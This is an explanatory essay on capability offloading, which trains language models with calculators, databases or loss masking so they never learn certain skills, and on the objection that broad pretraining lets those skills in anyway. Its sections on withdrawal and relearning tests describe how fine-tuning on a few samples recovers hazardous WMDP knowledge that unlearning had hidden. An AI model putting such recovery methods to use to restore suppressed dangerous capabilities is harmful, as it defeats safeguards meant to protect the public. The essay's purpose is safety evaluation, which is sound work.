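# The gradient-pressure argument for capability offloading, and the objection from broad pretraining

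## What is capability offloading, and how would anyone know it had worked?

Capability offloading is a way of training an AI model so that it does not learn a particular skill or body of knowledge. During training, developers supply the capability through an outside resource, such as a database, a calculator or a second model. They hope the model will rely on the resource instead of learning the capability itself. Whether this works depends on how each training step changes the model.

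### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds in real text, looks up which token actually followed, and computes the loss, which for a single token is

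$$\ell = -\ln p,$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6 there, and a model that gave it 90% has a loss of about 0.1.

For each weight, gradient descent calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and how steeply, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Over trillions of tokens, these steps add up to everything the model knows. The model learns skills such as grammar and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text. The case for offloading depends on the fact that the step is close to zero when the prediction is already nearly perfect.

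The first and largest stage of this process is pretraining on very varied text. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about moving capabilities from one model to another, describes pretraining as instilling general linguistic structure, and post-training as bringing a model's behaviour into line with what its developers want. Some developers add a "mid-training" stage between the two, using reasoning and question-answering data.

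Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, a program or a judge scores it, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model gets the same reward whether it works the answer out itself or uses a tool to get it.

### A model with a calculator

Suppose the pretraining text contains the sentence "37 boxes of 48 pencils make 1,776 pencils." An ordinary model has to predict "1,776" from the words before it. It can memorise this sentence, but the text contains millions of others like it with different numbers, and getting better at multiplying reduces the loss across all of them the most. Training therefore puts some ability to multiply into the weights, which researchers call in-weights learning.

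If the model has a calculator from the first day of training, the text just before the product contains a request, "37 × 48", and then the calculator's reply. The developers leave the reply out of the loss (loss masking), so the model never trains on predicting it. The model must still learn to write the request and copy the reply into the sentence, but it doesn't need to multiply at this point in the text.

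Even when offloading works perfectly, the model therefore still has to learn when to use the tool and what to ask it for. That knowledge is harmless when the tool is a calculator, but it might not be when the subject is dangerous, since a model that can query a virology database very well presumably knows a fair amount of virology.

The word "offloading" is also used more loosely, for any system that passes work to a helper. *SplitReason* (2025) trained a small language model to hand the hardest steps of a mathematics problem to a larger one. Another model marked the most difficult passages in 18,000 worked solutions, and the small model learned from the marked text to put tags around such passages. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a simulated estimate of the time saved. The large model completed nothing during that stage, and takes over the hard steps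 only when the finished system is in use. Offloading in the stricter sense requires the resource to be available while the weights are changing. The *SplitReason* method is a sensible way to save time, but it gives no particular reason to expect the small model to stay ignorant of the hard steps.

### Why anyone would want this

One motive is to save room in the weights, since a model that can look facts up might manage with fewer. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) reports moving factual knowledge into an outside database during pretraining. The resulting smaller models matched or beat much larger off-the-shelf ones, though the experiments were only at modest scale. The paper also points to easier maintenance. An editor can correct or delete a fact in a database by changing or removing one entry, which isn't possible when the fact is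 spread across billions of weights.

For AI safety, the most important reason to offload capabilities is to build models that lack a dangerous skill. If a model never learned to plan a cyberattack, users can't coax that skill out of it, and a thief who copied its weights without the resource would get less. The usual alternative is unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose knowledge it already has. Unlearning has held up poorly under attack, as the experiments below show, so keeping the model from learning the skill in the first place looks more attractive.

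### An early version of the worry

A 2022 forum post proposed lending abilities, or "superpowers", to reinforcement-learning agents during training, but its purpose was not to keep them incapable. The post grew out of the work behind *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal by three researchers who sign as Jeremy, Thomas and James, and who worked under John Wentworth in that year's SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. They were concerned about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal it learned turns out to be wrong. For example, an agent might learn to pursue yellow things when its designers wanted it to pursue coins.

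The suggested remedy was to let the agent act, now and then, without its normal limits. In a simple grid world with a coin to collect, it might walk through walls, teleport, rewrite any cell or move the coin. An agent that can bring about almost anything can try out many more situations and find out which of them earn a reward, and this should narrow down the goal it learns. (The post even has a calculator in it. A pupil who smuggles one into every test gets top marks and one day realises that 7 × 4 is still a mystery. The moral there concerned goals, but it fits abilities at least as well.)

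A commenter objected that the superpowers were too strong. An agent that can teleport to the coin will learn to do that and end the episode. It will acquire no other capabilities, and it will fail as soon as the superpower is gone. That outcome was a defect for the proposal, but it is what someone would want if their goal were a model without a certain skill.

A member of the team replied with a modified design. At random moments in training, the agent would enter an "imagination mode" with extra actions that each pushed its internal model of the world in a random direction. Each action's direction would stay fixed during one visit to this mode but change for the next, so the agent would have to judge the action by its consequences. The extra actions would be missing much of the time, so the agent would also have to learn the normal skills. Another reader worried that "always use the superpower"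 might be an easier policy to learn. The reply was similar, that training would include ordinary episodes and an agent that knew only the superpower would do badly in them. The experiment was still a plan, and nobody in the exchange had results.

The commenter had in mind an agent that always had its superpower, while the reply described one whose superpower came and went, so the two sides don't really contradict each other. Their cases differ in coverage, which is the share of times a skill is needed during all of training that the resource supplies the answer. The designer of a grid world sets the coverage, but it is much less clear that anyone sets it when a language model is pretrained.

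The general argument for offloading is that gradient descent changes weights only where a change lowers the loss. If a resource has already supplied the answer, the loss is low without the skill, so nothing pushes the model to learn it.

The objection is that in broad training, many tasks require the same skill where no resource helps, and these tasks often look quite different. The model can learn the skill from them and then use it even where the resource was supposed to make it unnecessary.

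### Absent, idle or hidden

Suppose that after training, the model with the calculator sends every multiplication to it. Its developers hoped for this behavior, but they can learn very little from it, because at least three different states of the weights would produce it.

The skill may be absent, meaning the model never learned to multiply. It may be idle, meaning the model can multiply well but uses the calculator whenever there is one. Or it may be hidden, meaning the weights hold most of what multiplication requires, perhaps picked up from other text, but the model's answers show no sign of it, with or without the calculator. A developer worried about dangerous skills needs them to be absent, because anyone who removes the resource can use an idle skill, and anyone able to do a little extra training can recover a hidden one.

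The obvious first check is the withdrawal test, in which an experimenter takes the calculator away and measures how well the model multiplies. A good score shows that the skill was idle. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may keep writing requests to the calculator and stall when no reply comes, which shows only that it has a habit. A careful experimenter therefore blocks the requests and gives the model a few worked examples of answering directly. If the score is still bad, the skill is probably not idle, but the test can't show whether it is absent or hidden.

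The relearning test is for that case, and it measures how little further training brings the skill back. The method comes from research on unlearning. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes an attack in which someone uses a small part of the data a model was supposed to forget to recover the erased knowledge. If a few examples restore far more than they could have taught, the rest must have been in the weights already.

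*Erase or Hide?* (2025) has a good design for testing whether knowledge has been removed. The researchers applied five common unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to make it lose a chosen set of facts. They then retrained the unlearned models on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested them only on the rest. Much of the knowledge came back. In most of the models, some returned even after benign retraining.

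An experiment in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) further strengthens the inference. It used WMDP, a set of test questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on a few relevant samples from one field restored lost knowledge in the other. For example, biology samples brought back answers about cybersecurity, which they can hardly have taught the model. Samples irrelevant to the forgotten material restored nothing. This is slightly at odds with the benign retraining result in *Erase or Hide?*, though the unlearning methods and data were different. The logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate states into words, also failed to reveal knowledge that fine-tuning then recovered. Failing to find knowledge by inspecting a model's internals is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

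Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal a hidden capability, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a clear example. The paper describes editing a model's weights to suppress a secret it had memorised. After the edit, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected the memorised material with a perfect score. The secret was also easy to restore by training. The paper counts it as recovered once the model gives it a probability above 0.90. When trained directly on the secret, the unedited model reached that mark in two steps of gradient descent. Models edited in various places took between one and three steps, and the edit the paper relies on was the quickest to undo, at one step.

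Slow relearning is less informative than fast relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, measuring the gain in accuracy on the forgotten questions. Two versions whose general behaviour was largely intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Others regained little, but unlearning had made them bad at everything, so their small gains don't show that it had succeeded. A relearning test therefore also needs to measure skills that nobody tried to remove.

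The attack can also be the wrong one. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, standard fine-tuning attacks did not bring back the classes that image classifiers had forgotten. The researchers designed another attack instead of concluding that the classes were gone. It exploits how a classifier's internal features cluster and needs only a few examples.

All of these experiments start with a model that once had the knowledge, so they show that the relearning test can expose a hidden capability, but not how an offloaded skill would behave. Multiplication is also harder to test than isolated facts, because a few hundred worked products may teach a model a general method that works on new products, even if it could not multiply at all beforehand. Relearning should therefore count as fast only if it is faster than learning in a model of the same size and general training that was never exposed to multiplication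 in any form. If the objection is right, broad pretraining does not produce such a model, so the experimenter has nothing to compare with.

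## Why should a supplied answer stop a model from learning to produce it?

The argument for offloading is about the training step, and most of it follows from one derivative. The withdrawal and relearning tests are applied after training.

Before a language model puts out probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for every possible token *k*. It then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

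$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If *y* is the token that really came next, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \delta_{yk},$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. The gradient on each score is therefore the model's error, the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose there are ten possible answers and an untrained model gives each of them 0.1. The gradient is −0.9 on the right answer and +0.1 on each wrong one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the right answer's score and lowers the rest. Once the model gives the right answer 0.99, the gradient there has shrunk to −0.01.

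Training adjusts weights, and the scores change as a result. By the chain rule, this token's contribution to the gradient on any weight *θ* is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k (p_k - \delta_{yk})\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

Every term in the gradient contains an error, so if the errors are all zero, the token changes no weights, whatever the network's design. This holds whether the model knew the answer or something else supplied it, which is the core of the case for offloading. Developers can supply the answer by deleting the target, by adding the resource's prediction to the model's, or by putting the answer in the context.

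### Deleting the target

Loss masking multiplies each token's loss by a number $m_i$, which is 0 for the tokens the model should not learn to produce and 1 for the rest:

$$L = \sum_i m_i\,\ell_i.$$

When a token is masked in training, its prediction error contributes nothing to the loss. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested the effect of this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*. They put an invented signature into 100 emails from the Enron company and fine-tuned the model on the collection, with and without the signature masked. The model trained without masking completed the signature every time when prompted with its opening, and produced it in 47% of samples when prompted with only a single space. The model trained with masking never produced it in either test. This is an easy case, since nothing else in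 the emails would help a model work out the signature's invented phone number.

The model still reads a masked token, however. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that every token has two roles in training: the model learns to predict it, and learns to use it to predict what follows. Masking removes only the first role. In one experiment, they replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible wrong ones. Masking the loss at exactly those positions repaired none of the damage, while flagging the same tokens as unreliable in the input, with the loss left on, repaired about 40%.

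In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts. They masked the toxic passages, which stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. The model wrote clearly less toxic text than one trained on the same posts without masking, yet its internal states were at least as useful for distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones. It had learned about the masked passages by predicting the text that came after them.

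That is a problem for anyone who wants the model to stay ignorant, and Rathi and Radford (2026) give an idea of its size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version masked the training loss on medical tokens but left them readable. Another also replaced them with a blank placeholder. The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The masked version needed about 3 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, and the blanked version needed 13 times as much. Leaving the tokens readable therefore cut the text needed to relearn the subject to roughly a quarter. A calculator's reply presumably teaches a model much less than a medical article does, since it is only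 a number.

### Adding the resource's prediction to the model's

A product of experts combines two models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used one to stop a model from learning shortcuts. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The standard datasets for this task contain giveaways, such as a "not" in the second sentence, which often goes with the label "contradiction". Karimi Mahabadi et al. trained a small model on only the second sentence, so that it could learn little except the giveaways. They combined it with the main model during training and discarded it afterwards.

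Write $p_B$ for the small model's probabilities (the resource, in the terms used here) and $p_M$ for the main model's. The combined prediction is

$$p_C(k) = \frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)},$$

and for a single example the gradient on the main model's weights is

$$\nabla L = -\sum_k \big(\delta_{yk} - p_C(k)\big)\,\nabla \ln p_M(k).$$

The term in brackets is the same kind of error as before, but computed from the combined prediction. The gradient with respect to the main model's own scores is $p_C(k) - \delta_{yk}$.

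Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe two limiting cases. If the resource gives the correct answer probability 1, $p_C(y) = 1$, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the resource gives every answer the same probability, that probability cancels out of the fraction, so the combined prediction is the main model's and training proceeds as if the resource weren't there.

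The untrained model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.1. If we add a resource that gives the right answer 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 among the other nine, the combined probability of the right answer is 0.99, so the gradient on that answer is −0.01 instead of −0.9. This is ninety times smaller, and the same as for a model that has almost finished learning, although this model has learned nothing yet.

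In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tested what happens as such a resource becomes more accurate. They took 20,000 sentence pairs and added a code to each that indicated the correct label with a chosen probability. A small model learned to read the code, and a larger model then trained with its predictions multiplied by the small model's. When the code was right most of the time, the larger model learned the real task better than a model trained in the ordinary way, which relied on the code. When the code was almost always right, the larger model also did badly, because the small model got hardly any examples wrong. That failure is encouraging for offloading, which aims to keep a model from learning what the resource already supplies.

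The effect was only partial with natural shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues also used test sentences that a model gets wrong if it judges by shared words. Accuracy on these rose from 27% with ordinary training to 56% with the product, which is about what guessing would achieve. These scores measure outputs, so separate tests are needed to find out whether the network still represents the shortcut internally.

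### Putting the answer in the context

In the calculator example, the product in the sentence still counts fully towards the loss, and the model gets it right by copying the supplied answer, which it first has to learn to do. At the start of training, it gives every answer a probability of 0.1, even with the right one in its context, so the gradient is the full −0.9. That gradient pushes the weights towards both copying and multiplying, so the argument holds only if the model learns to copy before it learns to multiply.

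Research on "gradient starvation" gives good reason to expect that a supplied answer will stop a model from learning to produce it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small example, in which a network sorts points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. When a slight shift made horizontal position almost enough by itself, the network ignored vertical position. Once it had sorted the points correctly, they contributed too little gradient for it to learn anything else.

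Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a more drastic case in language models. Their task is to find a route through a star-shaped graph, in which several paths run outwards from a central node and one of them ends at the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of connections and writes out the route node by node. During training it sees the correct route up to the node it is predicting. This makes every step after the first trivial, because each node has only one connection leading outwards, which the model can look up in the list. Only the first step requires finding out which path reaches the goal.

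The models learned the lookup almost perfectly. When the experimenters placed them on a random path, they followed it to its end whether or not the goal was there. But they chose the first step no better than chance, even after training on 200,000 graphs, and a pretrained GPT-2 failed in the same way. Models did learn the task when they had to write the route backwards, from the goal to the centre. On some of the easier graphs, models also learned it when they could not see the earlier part of the route during training.

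This result goes beyond what the argument for offloading requires. Nobody supplied the first step, and it kept its full loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that the model would have learned to trace the path one link at a time by predicting the later nodes, but it looked them up instead. The first step alone gives an all-or-nothing signal, since a method with one wrong link does no better than a guess. Multiplication is probably less fragile, because a model that gets only the size or the last digit of a product right has a lower loss than one that guesses.

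A prompt can supply a behaviour in much the same way as a fact. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on useful answers that are all in Spanish. If the training prompt asks for Spanish, Spanish answers are already likely, so training does less to make the model answer in Spanish everywhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) attributes the effect to reduced optimisation pressure. A second paper of the same name and year models it mathematically, and reports that instructions eliciting more of an unwanted behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards. The first paper adds that models might still learn the trait but show it only when something in the context triggers it.

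Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the effect of a supplied answer as one instance of "explaining away". If something other than the weights accounts for a trait in the training data, the weights don't need to change to account for it. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the post-training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model picked up substantially less of a trait when they supplied it through the prompt, supplied it by shifting the model's internal activity, or subtracted it from the reward.

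### What the argument takes for granted

A supplied answer keeps a skill out of the weights only if all of the following hold:

- The resource is present whenever training calls for the skill.
- Its answers are accurate.
- Using it is easier to learn than the skill.
- Asking it the right question does not itself require the skill.
- The weights that would hold the skill get no pressure to learn it from elsewhere.

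Experimenters can easily supply the answer wherever it is needed in a dataset they built themselves, as Sanh and colleagues did. This is much harder with web text, because multiplication turns up in recipes, invoices and forum arguments where nobody has inserted a calculator. Even small gaps in coverage matter, as a calculation below shows.

In the example with ten answers, a resource that makes one confident mistake in a hundred answers puts roughly twice as much total pressure on the model to learn the skill as one that is always right. When the resource gives a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, the gradient on the right answer is about −0.999, a hundred times larger than when the resource is right. The pressure from a mistake also lasts longer. After the model has learned to give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on its own, it still gets a gradient of about −0.5 when the resource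 is wrong, because the resource's error cancels most of what the model contributes. This matters more for search engines and helper models than for calculators, which are close to perfect.

How much easier it is to use a resource than to learn a skill depends on both. Copying a calculator's answer is far simpler than multiplying, so a model has a good chance of learning to copy before it learns to multiply. Looking up the capital of France may not be easier than remembering it, since the answer is one word and the question comes up constantly. A resource whose replies need interpretation would be even less likely to keep a model from learning the skill.

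How much a supplied answer stops a model from learning depends on what its requests must contain, since the model still has to learn to write them. A request to a chess engine contains only the position on the board, which a model could copy out without being able to play. A request to a tool that tests for a suspected fault in a program has to specify the fault, and a model that can do that has already done most of the debugging. Offloading would then move only the routine part of the work to the tool and leave the expertise in the model's weights.

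The objection from broad pretraining attacks the premise that no pressure to learn the skill comes from elsewhere. The gradient on a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the training data, and the argument shows only that some of the terms are near zero. Other tokens can push the same weight towards the same skill, and so can the text that follows a masked answer. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents, even though its developers had wanted English text.

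### What a zero gradient leaves in place

A zero gradient leaves a weight unchanged. If the model could already multiply when the calculator was introduced, training with the calculator will not remove that ability. A resource available from the start of training can therefore prevent a skill from forming, while one introduced after pretraining mostly changes whether the model uses the skill it has.

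An unused skill might still decay. Later training on other subjects can overwrite the weights that hold it. Many optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), and if a skill gets no gradient, nothing counters the shrinkage. But neither process targets the skill, and training will maintain weights that also serve another purpose, so relying on either process to remove a dangerous skill would be unwise.

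### When the gradient is small but not zero

Masking makes the gradient on a token exactly zero, whereas copying and a product of experts only make it small. Small gradients can still add up over a long training run.

In the ten-answer example, suppose for simplicity that training adjusts the scores directly in tiny steps. The model's own probability for the right answer then takes about 260 times as much training to climb from 0.1 to 0.5 with the resource as without it. The factor is larger than ninety because the gradient keeps shrinking as the model learns. A delay of that size effectively prevents the model from learning a fact that appears a few dozen times in the training text, but might not stop the model from learning a skill such as multiplication, which may come up millions of times.

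A theoretical result gives reason for similar caution. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved that when a linear classifier can sort all its training examples correctly, adding a fixed offset to the scores for each class doesn't change the boundary it approaches in the limit of long training. A product of experts also adds an offset to the scores, but a different one for each example, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The same reasoning seems to apply as long as the offsets are finite.

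Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while shrinking the loss on one of the two classes by a factor of up to 256. This strongly affected the classifier early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same finding from a small replication. A penalty on large weights brought some of the effect back, presumably because the weak pressure from the shrunken loss then had to overcome the penalty. Language models usually train on most of their text only a few times and never predict all of it correctly, so they are further from the point where the effect disappears than a classifier trained on 10,000 images.

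Optimisers make the problem worse. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, but developers mostly train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a toy problem in which a factor $\pi_k$ scales down the gradient on weight $w_k$, whose best value is zero. With step size *α*, plain gradient descent gives

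$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

after *t* steps, so a small $\pi_k$ means slow progress. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the direction of the gradient, and $\pi_k$ drops out altogether. In the ten-answer example, a weight that received a steady gradient of −0.01 would move about as fast under Adam as one that received −0.9. The ninetyfold reduction would be gone.

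Most real weights serve many purposes, so the typical gradient size that Adam divides by comes mainly from other tokens with much larger errors. A small push towards learning multiplication therefore stays relatively small after Adam's rescaling. This rescaling interferes with offloading most when a few weights serve the offloaded skill and little else, which is perhaps more likely for isolated facts than for general skills.

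Evidence suggests that the optimiser affects how well a model learns rare items. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found that plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the steps across whole weight matrices. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learned rare facts faster than Adam. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) analyses a simple memory that links pairs of vectors with *d* entries each. With enough examples per step, one step of Muon stores roughly *d* times as many items as one step of plain gradient descent.

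These experiments tested rare items that produce large errors. An offloaded skill produces frequent small errors, which none of the experiments tested. If anything, Adam should amplify frequent small errors more, as long as they keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

An advantage of masking is that it makes the gradient from the masked tokens exactly zero, which no optimiser can rescale. But masking works only on tokens that someone has found and marked, and the model can still learn what they contained from the text after them.

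## Can a database keep facts out of a language model's weights?

Isolated facts are probably the easiest thing to offload. A birth date is short, appears in few places, and hardly helps a model predict anything else. A database can return the date, and the model only has to copy it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, use Napoleon to illustrate the difference between such facts and general knowledge. Everyone has a mother and was born at some place and time, so a model may as well keep that knowledge in its weights. Napoleon's birth date, birthplace and mother's name are specific to him, so they are the kind of facts a supplied answer should keep out of the weights, if it can keep anything out.

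### How to train a limited memory language model

A later version of the same paper, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describes the method in full. The researchers took about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and turned its facts into triples of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon; birth date; August 15, 1769). OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to annotate the rest.

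The researchers also had to clean the sample. GPT-4o was given each passage whole, so it sometimes wrote a lookup that depended on information that came later in the text. A model that writes from left to right can't learn to make such a lookup. To remove these, the researchers briefly trained another model on the sample, measured how badly it predicted each lookup, and discarded the tenth with the worst predictions.

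The finished annotator inserted a lookup in front of every fact it recognised, so that a sentence about Napoleon became:

> Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The resulting 54.6 million triples became the database. The annotation took about one and a half times as much computation as training an ordinary 382-million-parameter model, but it needs to be done only once and would matter less for a larger model.

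The researchers then trained models of 124 to 382 million parameters from random weights, with eight passes through the annotated text. They excluded from the loss the value inside each lookup and the marker that closes it. When the trained model completes a lookup request, a program finds the database entry closest in meaning, inserts its value and lets the model continue. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups.

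### The value appears twice

The annotated sentence contains Napoleon's birth date twice, once inside the lookup and once in the original text. Masking covers only the copy inside the lookup, so the other counts fully towards the loss. Training a limited memory language model (LMLM) therefore combines two methods from the previous section. It removes the date as a target where the answer isn't yet in the context, and it supplies the answer where the date remains a target.

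The method needs the masking because the model would otherwise have to predict the date from the name and the relation alone, which is the memorisation the researchers wanted to avoid. It also needs the repetition, since the model would get little practice at using a returned value in a sentence without it.

For the repeated copy, as with the calculator, the result depends on whether the model learns to copy before it memorises. Copying is probably quick to learn here, because one rule works for all 54.6 million triples, while most individual facts come up rarely.

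After one pass through the text, the researchers measured how much the supplied values helped, to find which facts were most worth offloading. They compared the LMLM's loss on the few tokens after each lookup with an ordinary model's loss on the same words. For half of the lookups, the LMLM's loss was lower by at least 1.25 per token on average, which means it gave the right token about three and a half times the probability, so it had evidently started copying the supplied values early.

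The difference was below 0.13 for a tenth of the lookups, many of which were hardly needed. For example, one annotated sentence places Kagoshima District, Kagoshima in Kagoshima Prefecture, which any model could work out from the name, and the difference there was 0.003. By contrast, the difference was 3.31 for the name of the biomedical company that Joseph Avellone, an American doctor and politician, once ran.

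An LMLM also learns something from writing its requests, because they still count toward the training loss. A request for the name of someone's thesis supervisor implies that the person wrote a thesis. The preceding text has usually made this clear already, but the model still gets practice at predicting which questions apply to which people.

### What Co-LMLM changes

Many facts don't fit the form of entity, relation and value, so *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does away with written requests. The model writes a single marker where a fact should come, and its internal state at that point, a long list of numbers, serves as the query. The database stores the text of each fact with a similar list and returns the text whose list best matches the query.

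To teach the model to produce useful queries, an annotator paired every fact in the training text with a question that the fact answers. An extra term in the loss pushed the model's state at the marker towards its state after reading the matching question, and away from its states after reading other questions. Because a fact can now be any stretch of text, the Wikipedia database grew to about 240 million entries.

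Feldman and colleagues masked everything after the opening marker, up to and including the closing one. It is unclear from their loss formula whether the value appears again afterwards, but other details suggest that it does. They say the model is trained to copy what the database returns, and in their sample outputs it restates each value after retrieving it. They also prepared a reworded version of every fact so that the retrieved text would differ from the document's wording. For example, the training text apparently contains "May 21, 1925" inside the masked part, followed by the document's unmasked "21 May 1925".

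If so, Co-LMLM also relies on the model learning to copy before it learns the facts. Copying is slightly harder in Co-LMLM because the model has to rephrase the value instead of repeating it, so the supplied answer may take a little longer to reduce the pressure to memorise.

### What is left when the database is gone

Each method's developers ran withdrawal tests. The scores in the table are all percentages. In T-REx, a model completes a short factual statement, and in TriviaQA it answers general-knowledge questions. FactScore is the share of claims in a model's biographies of real people that are supported by a reference source. The "web" model trained mainly on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with some Wikipedia text at the end.

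| Model | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Without database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M, Wikipedia | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| LMLM, 382M, Wikipedia | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
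| Co-LMLM, 360M, web | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Both papers emphasise how far the scores fall when the database is removed. That drop shows how much the model relies on the database, not how much offloading kept out of its weights. Measuring the latter requires comparing the score without the database to an ordinary model's score. The LMLM's FactScore falls from 31.9 to 12.8 without its database, but the ordinary model scores only 14.0. Results on T-REx and TriviaQA are better evidence that offloading did keep facts out of the weights. Without their databases, the LMLM scores 13.5 points below the ordinary model on T-REx, and Co-LMLM scores half as much as the ordinary model on TriviaQA after web training.

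The scores are well above zero, which suggests that the database didn't keep every fact out of the weights, but some of the correct answers are guesses. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the expected next word is "actor". A model with no information about Sahni might well get that right, especially as the test accepts the answer anywhere in the first five words. Neither paper reports how well a model would do by guessing alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the 38.5 score comes from memory.

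Feldman and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, whose answers are hard to guess. Its questions are deliberately difficult, and each has a single indisputable answer. The Wikipedia-trained Co-LMLM scored 21.2 with its database and 0.7 without it. But the ordinary model scored only 0.3, so there was almost no memorization for offloading to prevent.

Some of the remaining knowledge probably comes from mentions that the annotator missed. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the annotations on 25 Wikipedia articles, and it found that their annotator had missed 19 of 723 facts, about one in 38. That is good coverage for a fact mentioned once, but if the misses were random, a fact mentioned a hundred times would have a 93% chance of at least one unmasked mention. A model rarely memorises something from one mention, but a very common fact would have hundreds of unmasked mentions.

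The misses are also systematic. Feldman and colleagues' instructions for annotating the seed documents exclude anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as Paris being the capital of France. The best-known facts come up most often, so they already exert the most pressure on the weights, and the annotator leaves them unmasked by design. This is sensible if the aim is a small model that answers questions well, but someone who wanted to keep a model ignorant of a subject would have to annotate its best-known facts too.

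The FactScore results for Co-LMLM are odd. Without its database, the Wikipedia-trained model scores 18.7, while the ordinary model scores 10.0. Training with a database that supplied facts can hardly have made the model memorise more of them. More likely, it writes differently, perhaps making fewer or safer claims, so a larger share of them is true. That makes FactScore a poor measure of what the weights contain.

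### Did broader text let more facts in?

If the objection from broad pretraining is right, more knowledge should end up in the weights when the training text is more varied. At first sight, the TriviaQA results support this, since the score without the database rises from 6.0 after Wikipedia training to 9.2 after web training.

But the two runs also differed in length. The reported settings imply about 52 billion training tokens for the Wikipedia run and 89 billion for the web run. The Wikipedia run repeated a few billion tokens of text many times, while the web run used most of its text about once. Either difference could have affected what the model retained, and training on web text may simply have made it better at answering questions.

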